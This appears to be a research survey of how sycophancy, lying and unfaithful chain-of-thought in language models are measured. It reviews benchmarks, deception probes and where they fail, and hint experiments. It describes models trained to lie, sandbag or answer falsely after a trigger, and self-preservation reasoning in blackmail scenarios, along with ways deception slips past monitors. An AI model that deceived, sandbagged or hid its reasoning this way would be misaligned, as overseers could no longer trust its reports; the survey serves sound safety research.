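When a model changes its answer because a user pushes back, each of its replies may be reasonable in isolation. Suppose a model recommends a fixed-rate loan. The user replies, "I really don't think so," and the model recommends a variable-rate loan instead. Either loan might be sensible, but the user gave no new reason to change the recommendation. If the user had mentioned a plan to repay the loan within a year, the same change could have been good advice. A judge who read only the model's replies couldn't tell the two conversations apart.

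Vennemeyer and colleagues used SYCON-Bench, in which users press a false belief over several turns. The test records the first turn at which the model fails to challenge the belief and the number of times the model changes its stance. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the first failure come 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. The effects on the number of stance changes were closer, at 0.14 and 0.10. The first measure identifies a single turn, but a reader still has to compare it with the earlier turns to see what went wrong.

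### Agreement between human raters

People tend to agree more about whether a response is sycophantic than about how severe the sycophancy is or what form it takes. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, three of the authors labelled 200 items. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 both for whether the final answer was sycophantic and for whether the reasoning was. When they classified how the reasoning had drifted, pairwise kappa was only 0.35 to 0.46.

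In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), raters who were not independent of the author agreed more on a yes-or-no verdict (average kappa 0.58) than on a five-point severity scale (0.21). The 0.21 may exaggerate their disagreement, because ordinary kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as being as far apart as scores of 1 and 5. In *FIGS* (2026), which covers multi-turn conversations, trained raters gave the same score on a four-point scale only slightly more than half the time, but were within one point of each other in 91.9% of cases.

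The *FIGS* raters also recorded which rules a model had broken. The average overlap between two raters' lists, measured as the number of rules on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.229. Among pairs who had given the same severity score, it was 0.828. Much of the apparent disagreement about rules arose because a rater's severity score determined which rules they could cite.

Judgements about social sycophancy seem harder. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, human raters agreed on moral endorsement 75.2% of the time. The AI judge matched the majority of raters 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. Together, these figures imply that chance would produce 50% agreement. If the same chance rate applied between the human raters, their kappa would be about 0.5.

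Li and colleagues tested their three conditions on 48 items with three annotators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.67 for the final label and 0.72 for whether the reply had become less truthful, critical or complete. It was lowest, at 0.46, for the condition about the prompt, which was whether the user had expressed a belief, preference or self-image.

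## Deception

A model that agrees with a false claim may be misinformed, or it may be lying, meaning it has the right answer available and writes the wrong one anyway. A reply can also deceive when every sentence in it is true. A reader can often mark a false word, but can't tell from the text alone what the model believed or left out.

### Errors, lies and misleading truths

Suppose a flat flooded in 2022, but the letting agency's records don't mention it. A prospective tenant asks the agency's AI assistant whether the flat has ever flooded, and the assistant replies, "No, the flat has never flooded." A reader who knows the flat's history could highlight "never" as the false word. In other false statements, the reader would highlight a name, a number or a verb, such as the year if the reply dated the flood to 2012.

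In the second version, the records do mention the flood, but the agency has told the assistant to let the flat by Friday, and the assistant gives the same reply. The highlight still falls on "never", and the same correction would fix the reply. The reply is a lie because it contradicts the model's own information, but that contradiction can't be seen from the reply alone.

In the third version, the assistant has the same records and replies, "The landlord replaced the drains last year, and the current tenants have never reported a leak." Both statements are true, but the tenants moved in after the repair. Either statement would be a fine answer to a question about the plumbing. Adding "It flooded in 2022" would make the reply honest, but deleting one of the statements wouldn't. The reply is deceptive because it leaves out the flood, and the choice of reassuring facts makes that omission harder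 to notice.

Language models that judge honesty from text tend to confuse the first two cases. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a model judged statements written by people. When it wrongly called a truthful statement deceptive, its most common reason was that the statement misrepresented facts or science. It also judged many lies truthful because they were coherent and fitted the facts.

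### Establishing what a model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares the truth, a model's belief and its statement. Researchers infer the model's belief from the answers it gives when it has no reason to mislead. The model is accurate if its belief is true. It lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the reader to accept the statement as true. A model that states a false belief is therefore making an honest error. On a yes-or-no question, a model with a false belief could lie by stating the truth.

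Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples pairs a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false, with neutral questions about the same fact. Ren and colleagues ask for the fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A judge model converts each reply into a value, such as "yes" or "11.4%", and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief and can't be scored as lying. The researchers don't measure intent separately, because the scenarios are written so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result on 86.4%.

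Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). If Ren and colleagues had only counted false statements, without separating honesty from accuracy, they could have mistaken the gain in knowledge for a gain in honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the ten they list had lying rates between 26.6% and 63.0%.

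Neutral questions are less informative about models that developers have trained to say false things. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might still represent it as blue, have changed its belief, or have learned the phrase as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

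Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs show in their chain of thought. Some treat every user as female, or every user as male, but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one of the "female" models used feminine word forms. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. This is good evidence of a belief, but requiring such evidence biases the test set. Researchers can verify the belief behind a lie only if they have already detected that belief in some way, so the test set can't include lies that leave no evidence.

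Whether a false statement made in role-play counts as a lie depends on the definition. If a model playing a flat-earther calls the earth flat, the statement contradicts what it would say as an assistant but fits the character. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count such statements as lies in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, because a user would receive the same false information either way. Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case the statement wouldn't be a lie under their definition.

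### What deception probes respond to

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues developed a probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) that many later studies test or adapt. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe uses the same design, in which the two classes of training examples contain the same unfinished facts and differ only in the instruction to be honest or dishonest.

The probe scores every token of a response and averages the scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores rather than of response averages. With the correction, the detection rate on role-play lies fell to 73.2%.

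The drop means the corrected threshold was higher, which could happen if a few short control responses scored high throughout. Suppose 98 control responses have 300 low-scoring tokens each and two have 10 high-scoring tokens each. The high scores make up 0.07% of the tokens but 2% of the responses. They would barely affect a threshold based on tokens, so both responses would set off false alarms.

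On the 13 trained models, the same kind of probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) of 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. If false alarms stayed at 1%, a score of 0.52 would mean catching about 5% of the lies. The AUROC was still 0.75, so the probe's scores contained some information that the threshold didn't use. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

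In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to test what determines a probe's success. They varied the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of facts explained 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, even though one token option used only the chat's formatting markers, which contain none of the answer. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave similar figures. The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content.

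They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Across ten test sets, the general probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the single probe that did best on validation data had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the mean to 0.797. That figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probes using the test results, and the best of 16 probes will beat a typical one partly by luck. Some of the gain over the general probe still seems real, because the probe that did best on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

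On one set of MASK questions, the general probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate lies as more honest than true answers. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully when asked whether the company had known of software problems before two crashes. The general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

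Von Klinski and colleagues tested this confusion directly. They asked three models yes-or-no questions, both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician. In the first comparison, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed whether the answer was true. In the second, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. A further test gave a correct answer in the wrong format and an incorrect one in the required format, such as "(13)" and "[11]" when the sum was 7 + 6 and the prompt asked for square brackets. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

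| What distinguished the two classes in training | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Format test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction only (an earlier probe, similar data) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instruction and answer, read from the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truth of a stated fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
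| Truth of the answer, after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Truth of the answer, including prompts that demand a false one | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first and third probes did worse than guessing once the prompt stopped revealing the label. In the format test, every probe except the last rated the wrong but obedient answers as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, the last one, on cases where obedience and truth conflict, so its perfect score on this test isn't surprising. The training pairs may not explain every result, because the second probe also learned from instructions alone but held up fairly well under a shared prompt.

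### Traces of the false claim

The last three rows of the table support the view that false claims leave consistent traces. When two answers follow the same prompt, any difference in their scores must come from the answers. A probe trained on true and false answers can therefore respond to something in the answer itself. The AI Liar test instead kept the answer fixed and varied the prompt.

A probe may be detecting a difference in tone rather than the false claim. In one of von Klinski and colleagues' examples, the assistant cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" for the moon landing, while the conspiracy theorist calls it "obvious" that the government faked it. The format test is better evidence because bracketed numbers have little tone to detect, and the new probe still separated them.

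A probe can read the trace at a later position than the words it came from. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe reads the marker that ends the reply, which is the same in every example, so the information must come from earlier tokens. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) also used only the final position, because combining tokens lowered accuracy. Their probes separated arguments for right and wrong answers with 70% to 80% accuracy in models of 7 billion parameters or more, and above 90% in versions trained to reason. They then repeatedly removed the direction the probe had used and trained a new probe. Depending on the model, they found between 20 and nearly 100 useful directions, so the information isn't confined to a single direction.

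Researchers could locate the trace in the text by keeping the prompt and the rest of the sentence fixed, swapping "never" for "once", and comparing the scores before and after that word. A jump at the swapped word would be evidence that the trace starts there. A high score before it would have to come from the prompt or the opening words.

People can often mark the parts of an account where they lied. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had about 1,000 participants write a true account of an event in their lives and a deceptive version of it, then copy out the parts they had made up. The lies took up about a third of a typical deceptive account. The instructions encouraged mostly true accounts, since participants had to add false details to a real event rather than invent a new one. Although participants could identify their own lies, a fine-tuned language model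 separated the true accounts from the deceptive ones with only 64% accuracy.

A signal that marks deception when a model judges a response may not be active when the model writes one. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models' activations while the models judged finished responses. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 when the responses appeared without their reasoning. On activations recorded while the models wrote responses, the same probes ranked the deceptive response in a pair above the honest one 66% to 69% of the time, no better than many random directions. Averaging over the whole response may have hidden a brief signal.

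### Token probabilities and reported belief

A lie might also show in the probabilities of the words, if the model has to choose a less likely answer. Asad and colleagues averaged the probability of each token the model wrote:

C = (1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A judge model labelled responses as deceptive or not, and the experiment tested whether a low C predicted the label. On a set of scenarios with conflicting incentives, including prompts that requested false answers, the AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.46 for Qwen3-32B and 0.40 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Deceptive responses therefore contained less probable tokens in GPT-OSS-20B and slightly more probable ones in GLM-4.7-Flash. On another test set, the AUROC for GLM-4.7-Flash was 0.68, so the direction can change even within one model.

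These results don't rule out a drop in probability at the false word, because the average also covers the reasoning, the rest of the answer and the model's reports about its own confidence.

Asking the model was more informative. Asad and colleagues had each model rate how likely its answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly it could defend it. When no prompt had asked for a falsehood, low ratings for correctness predicted deception with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on two test sets, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Low ratings persisted when the model saw only the question and its answer in a new conversation. The method failed on some models trained to answer falsely after a trigger, such as a female name in the prompt. Two of these rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be true on average. Either they had adopted the false answers or their reports were unreliable, and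 the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looks for signs of conflict in the network as a whole. The method arranges a layer's activations in a matrix and calculates its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / Σᵢ σᵢ,

averaged over layers. It is high when eight directions leave much of the activity unexplained. Nyoma compared a model that answered correctly unless a trigger word appeared with one trained only on the same wrong answers. In the small GPT-2 model, residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.076 for honest answers and 0.077 for the model that had learned only wrong answers. This suggests that the measure reflects more than being wrong. But the comparison model had learned from prompts without the trigger, so the extra word could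 explain part of the gap.

In every pair of honest and deceptive responses to the same question, the deceptive one had the higher residual rank, including all 40 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B. Pairing makes the task easier. If three honest answers score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and the matching lies score 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, each lie scores higher than its match, but the AUROC across questions is only 0.67. A monitor normally has one response and no honest version to compare it with. In an unpaired test on the smallest Qwen model, honest mistakes also scored higher than correct answers (0.208 against 0.176), so a high score could mean uncertainty. The scores separated lies from mistakes better in the larger models, and perfectly in Phi-3-mini.

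Lie prompts were usually longer than honest ones, but when Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens, the lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs. Repeated filler adds length but little variety, so the richer content of the role-play prompts could still contribute to the difference. Even if the signal is real, it is one number for the whole sequence and can't show which words are false.

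### Omissions and longer deceptions

Most tests of deception concern false statements. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (misleading with true statements through framing or emphasis). All 50 benchmarks they reviewed test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on distortion. Researchers have to specify what the reply should have included to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for distortion. MASK deliberately leaves out omissions. *SEPSIS* (2023), by contrast, is a dataset devoted to lies of omission, labelled by the type of omission and the intent behind it.

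Probes trained on instructions could have an advantage here, because they don't need the response to contain a false word. Natarajan and colleagues' probe for evasion reached an AUROC of 0.999 on artificial scenarios in which a prompt told the model whether to evade a question. But the probe may have detected the instruction rather than the evasion, and several other probes also did well on that set. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, probes for concealment raised the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

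Evidence about deception over several turns is thin. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK, one part of which tests whether a model repeats a falsehood it has already told. On these cases, Natarajan and colleagues' general probe scored 0.565 and the best specialised probe scored 0.727. However, the probes' rankings on the two halves of the data were only weakly correlated (0.20), so the best specialised probe may not do as well on new conversations.

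Some deceptions are visible only across several responses. Cooney and colleagues trained one kind of model that makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but answers normally in other languages. A reader could mark the wrong number in a single answer and suspect only an ordinary error. The pattern shows only when the model gets the same question right in Spanish, so detecting it from text requires a set of conversations, which is more than any response-level label covers. It is also unclear whether the probes would work on models that plan and act over many steps, because Natarajan and colleagues tested conversations and question answering, and von Klinski and colleagues tested single replies.

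## Unfaithful reasoning

Cooney and colleagues could check what their deceptive models believed because the models revealed it in their chains of thought. Such checks work only if the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning "unfaithful" when it doesn't, but they also use that word for reasoning that misreports a document in the prompt. A reader with the document can usually mark the step that misreports it, but there is often no step to mark when a model leaves out what led it to its answer.

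Suppose a museum's notice lists tickets at £10 for adults and £5 for children, with free entry for children on Sundays. A user pastes in the notice and asks what two adults and a child would pay on a Saturday. The model writes, "Children enter free, so the two adult tickets come to £20," when the right total is £25. Anyone with the notice can mark "Children enter free" as the error. But if the user had added, "I think it's £20," the model could have written the same words either because it misread the notice or because it started from the user's figure and made up a reason to fit.

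In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call the two properties context faithfulness and process faithfulness. A step is context-faithful if the supplied text supports each of its claims, either directly or by valid deduction. Reasoning is process-faithful if it reflects how the model made its decision. A step can misread the notice and still be the model's real reason, and a model can describe the notice correctly throughout after taking its answer from elsewhere. In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between observable and causal faithfulness. They work on the observable kind because it is the one they can evaluate from the text.

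### Steps that misreport a source

Pham and colleagues had ten models reason over supplied texts. Two of the four datasets require what they call grounding, which means linking facts from several Wikipedia passages. The other two come from entrance and civil-service exams and require what they call inference, which means making deductions from a single passage. Two human annotators independently labelled each of 2,044 steps in 437 chains of thought, with a kappa of 0.82. Annotators in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues hardly ever agreed on exact spans. Pham and colleagues' annotators had an easier task because they received ready-made steps and could check each one against a text.

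The annotators found 44.0% and 49.0% of steps unfaithful on the two grounding datasets, and 29.4% and 30.8% on the two inference datasets. Pham and colleagues suggest that linking facts across passages gives a model more chances to make mistakes. The figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in general, because the test set consists of chains on which three AI judges had disagreed.

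Annotators can mark some omissions in this kind of data. One of the eight error categories covers steps that wrongly claim that information is missing from the text, so annotators can mark the claim. If a model skips the same information without saying so, they have nothing to mark until the model draws a conclusion that the information contradicts.

The final answer was still right in 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, so checking only final answers would have passed those chains. Some of the faulty steps were probably irrelevant to the question. In other cases the model may have known the answer from its training and written a bad derivation of it, which would also make the reasoning process-unfaithful. Labels based on comparing steps with a source can't distinguish between these explanations.

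### The hint experiment

Process faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can observe directly how a model decided. Researchers therefore introduce an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gives a short history of the method. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a biasing feature in a prompt could influence a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

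Young tested 12 open-weight models, again including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. These models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. A program searched both parts of each of these responses for keywords, such as "professor" for a hint from an authority or "leaked" for a hint based on improperly obtained information.

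| | Keyword in the answer | No keyword in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyword in the reasoning** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **No keyword in the reasoning** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of cases, a reader can point to words in the reasoning that have no counterpart in the answer. In 11.8%, neither text contains words a reader could point to. The models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answer. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. GPT-OSS-120B used no keywords in 819 answers.

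However, a keyword is weak evidence of disclosure. In an earlier study of nearly the same responses, Young had a language model judge the full reasoning, and hints from a professor had the lowest faithfulness rate of the six kinds, 53.9%. In the keyword count, the reasoning contained a relevant word in about 97% of those cases. Young warns that the two methods may not be comparable. Both figures could be right if the reasoning often mentions the professor without disclosing that the professor's opinion determined the answer. Some keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can also appear for unrelated reasons when the reasoning is thousands of tokens long.

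Stricter detectors have the opposite problem. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) used 25 text patterns to detect when models disclosed a hidden instruction. On 120 hand-labelled chains, the patterns raised no false alarms but found only 72.3% of the disclosures. According to Young, the choice of classifier alone can shift a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points.

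### True sentences and a missing cause

When a hint leads a model to a wrong answer, a careful reader may still find a bad argument in the reasoning, but there may be none to find if the answer is a matter of judgement. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They changed only the name on the résumé, so that it suggested, for example, a Black woman or a White man. For each name on each of eight résumés, they generated 500 chains of thought and grouped the sentences by meaning.

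Some groups of sentences lowered the chance of an interview, such as remarks that the candidate's previous job was more senior. The model wrote the influential sentences at different rates for different names, and the difference in a group's frequency between the two names correlated with its effect on the decision (r = 0.25). On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

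A remark that a candidate's previous job was more senior can be true, relevant and part of the real reason for the decision. The fault is that the candidate's name changed how likely the model was to make the remark, and this influence almost never appears in models' stated reasoning. A reader couldn't find the fault in one response, and deleting the remark wouldn't fix it. Adding a sentence acknowledging the name's influence would make the reasoning faithful, but the decision would be just as biased.

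*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls such omissions failures of completeness. In faithful reasoning, the prompt P influences the answer A only through the chain of thought C (P → C → A). If a hint changes the answer but the chain stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint, some of the influence went directly from P to A. In the résumé experiment, by contrast, most of the measured influence passed through the chain, because the name changed which true sentences the model wrote.

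Leaving the cause of an answer out of an explanation doesn't make any particular word of the explanation wrong, even when researchers know exactly which sentence changed the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into a model's own reasoning, such as a note to avoid naming Lincoln, and checked whether the model cited them when it explained its answer. The hints changed the answers, but models almost never disclosed the more extreme hints. Qwen3-235B, which was relatively open about plausible hints, disclosed 17.9% of the extreme ones.

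### What annotators can label

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 reasoning chains from four models on questions in logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. Two experts read each chain and labelled its process faithfulness. If they judged a chain unfaithful, they named the steps responsible. Their instructions were to judge whether the reasoning was consistent, open and causally connected to the answer, not whether the answer was right.

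Since the annotators couldn't observe the model's internal process, they relied on outward signs. The two most common of the eight signs were skipped steps (24.4%) and one-sided attention to the option the model chose (19.7%). Annotators could also answer "uncertain" when the reasoning was ambiguous or gave too little information. They needed this option because a smooth, complete argument may be the model's real reasoning or a justification for an answer it already had. The résumé chains would be hard to label for this reason, and an annotator might well call them faithful.

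Final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the domain. But the annotators had first discussed their disagreements, tried to persuade each other, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The figures therefore don't measure how often two people would reach the same verdict independently.

Some annotations in the published examples are also open to doubt. In one example, a model correctly answers that "coma" was never an abbreviation and explains that it comes from the Greek for deep sleep. The annotators marked three steps as unfaithful because they thought the model had reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation. Another reader might see no reversal, since a word with a Greek origin needn't be an abbreviation. In a second example, the annotators marked five steps with the comment that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", but they were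 guessing, since they couldn't see how the model reached its answer.

Annotators also judged reasoning unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong. By Shen and colleagues' counts, they did so in 204 of 393 responses with wrong answers (52%) and 185 of 790 with correct ones (23%). Some association is expected, because gaps in logic can cause wrong answers and also look like unfaithfulness. The labels therefore partly measure the quality of the argument.

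In 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, an AI judge that read the whole chain matched the human labels better than one that inspected individual steps. Shen and colleagues explain that the step judge penalised mistakes, which a faithful chain can contain. Another test inserts a mistake into the chain and checks whether the answer changes. Its average F1 was about 45, compared with 62 for the whole-chain judge. Shen and colleagues note that such tests work only if the edit changes a step that matters to the answer. The test may also have scored lower because it measures whether the reasoning affects the answer, whereas the annotators may have judged how the reasoning looked.

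### Unlearning a single step

Another weakness of editing the text is that a model can restore a deleted fact from memory. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the content of a step from the model itself. They split a chain of thought into sentences and, for each one, briefly trained a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less probable. The altered copy then answered the question without writing a chain of thought.

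Let y be the answer of the original model M, and let Mᵢ be the copy that has unlearned step i. The hard score applies to the whole chain and the soft score to one step:

hard = 1 if at least one Mᵢ gives an answer other than y, and 0 otherwise

softᵢ = p(y | M) − p(y | Mᵢ).

If the original model gives its answer a probability of 0.8 and unlearning the third step lowers this to 0.3, that step has a soft score of 0.5. A negative score means that unlearning the step made the original answer more likely.

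Across four small models and four sets of questions, the hard score was 1 for 22% to 71% of chains. Tutek and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on faithfulness. An answer may stay the same because the unlearning failed, because the model had a second valid route to it, or because the chain was unfaithful. But accidental changes raise the figure. Unlearning a step also changed the answers to 0.5% to 5% of unrelated questions, depending on the model and dataset. At a rate of 3%, a chain of five steps with independent side effects would have about a 14% chance of at least one accidental change.

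Readers were poor at identifying the steps that mattered by this measure. Their ratings of how well each step supported the model's answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft scores. The correlation rose to 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues left out steps whose removal had made the answer more likely. The method can't detect an unmentioned hint, because there is no sentence about the hint to unlearn.

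### One decisive sentence or many small pushes

Resampling measures the effect of a sentence by having the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning from a chosen point, without altering the model. Bogdan and colleagues applied it to 20 chains of thought on ten difficult maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered earlier steps changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. A quicker method, which makes the model answer immediately, ranked calculations highest, but it can underestimate the effect of early sentences. At least in these chains, some sentences mattered much more than others.

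A sentence that states a motive may have little effect on what the model does. In the blackmail scenarios, Macar and colleagues found sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These were easy to remove by resampling, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that made a plan had more influence. This kind of unfaithfulness can be marked at the sentence that gives the uninfluential reason, but a reader would need the resampling results to identify it. Macar and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, since a motive could operate inside the model without depending on the sentence that expresses it.

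To find where an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning, Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

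The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues added sentences. If the hint acted through one sentence, the share should have jumped when they added it. They conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Models often write "Wait" when they begin to reconsider, and the word appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that such chains of thought can sound plausible and are hard to catch by looking for flaws in the logic.

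The gradual rise is not specific to hints, because any chain that argues for option B will tend to push the model towards B as more of it is copied. Comparing these chains with ones that reached B without a hint would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. The drop in "Wait" is more direct evidence, because it comes from comparing reasoning with and without a hint.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure unfaithfulness separately for the final answer and for the whole chain. The two dimensions in the title are faithfulness and efficiency. A language model first identifies, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. In the museum example, the total follows from the ticket prices and the number of visitors, but not from a remark about opening hours. Liu and colleagues then calculate how much the model's prediction of a step depends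 on earlier steps inside that set (D₂) and on other earlier steps (D₁). The unfaithfulness score is

U = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

For the whole chain, they add up D₁ and D₂ over all steps and the answer before dividing.

They tested the scores by giving Qwen3-30B extra help and telling it not to mention the help. In one condition, the prompt supplied the model's own earlier answer and stated that an expert considered it correct. In the other, it supplied an outline of intermediate goals. These are the average scores, in per cent:

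| Dataset | Part scored | No help | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole chain | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole chain | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole chain | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

The endorsed answer raised the score for the final answer but not for the whole chain. The outline raised the whole-chain score, most clearly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On Omni-MATH-2 that score rose by only 0.8 points, and each average had a standard error above 0.4. So where the unfaithfulness appears depends on what the model leaves out of its reasoning, and scoring only the last step or only the whole chain can miss it. The scores measure dependence on earlier steps, though, so they reflect help in the prompt only indirectly.

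For Qwen3-30B, the answer score also correlated more strongly with the model's uncertainty about the answer (rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.80) than the whole-chain score did (0.04 to 0.15). Neither score consistently predicted whether the answer was correct.

### Unmentioned influences that did no work

Failing to mention a hint is unfaithful only if the hint affected the answer. Suppose a model chooses option B 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. If the hint never drives the model away from B, then 20 of every 50 B answers given with the hint would have been B anyway. Counting all 50 as influenced would overstate the problem, and a researcher could not tell from any single response whether the hint had changed the answer. Young's count has this weakness because it includes every response that matched the hint's wrong option, whatever the model would have chosen without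 the hint.

Every model tested in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a LessWrong post, followed a simple hint without disclosing it more often than it gave the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. A low figure can also mean that a model seldom uses hints. According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, another LessWrong post, Anthropic found its own tests less informative for Claude Opus 4 because that model used the clues in prompts much less often than earlier models did.

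A related objection is that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this with faithful@k, a measure that takes k samples for each question instead of one. With a professor's hint, the score of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 samples. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference with two other kinds of hint. The paper concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor's hint is consistent with incompleteness.

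If one faithful sample in k is enough, the measure rises quickly with k even when disclosure is rare. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its chains would mention it at least once in 16 independent samples 89% of the time. This shows that the model can disclose the hint, but a user who receives one of the other 87% of chains doesn't learn about it. The copying experiment by Macar and colleagues supports a narrower version of the objection. The reasoning still favoured the hinted answer after they had removed the hint, so it influenced the answer and didn't just justify a decision already made, though it was an incomplete account of why the model chose that answer.

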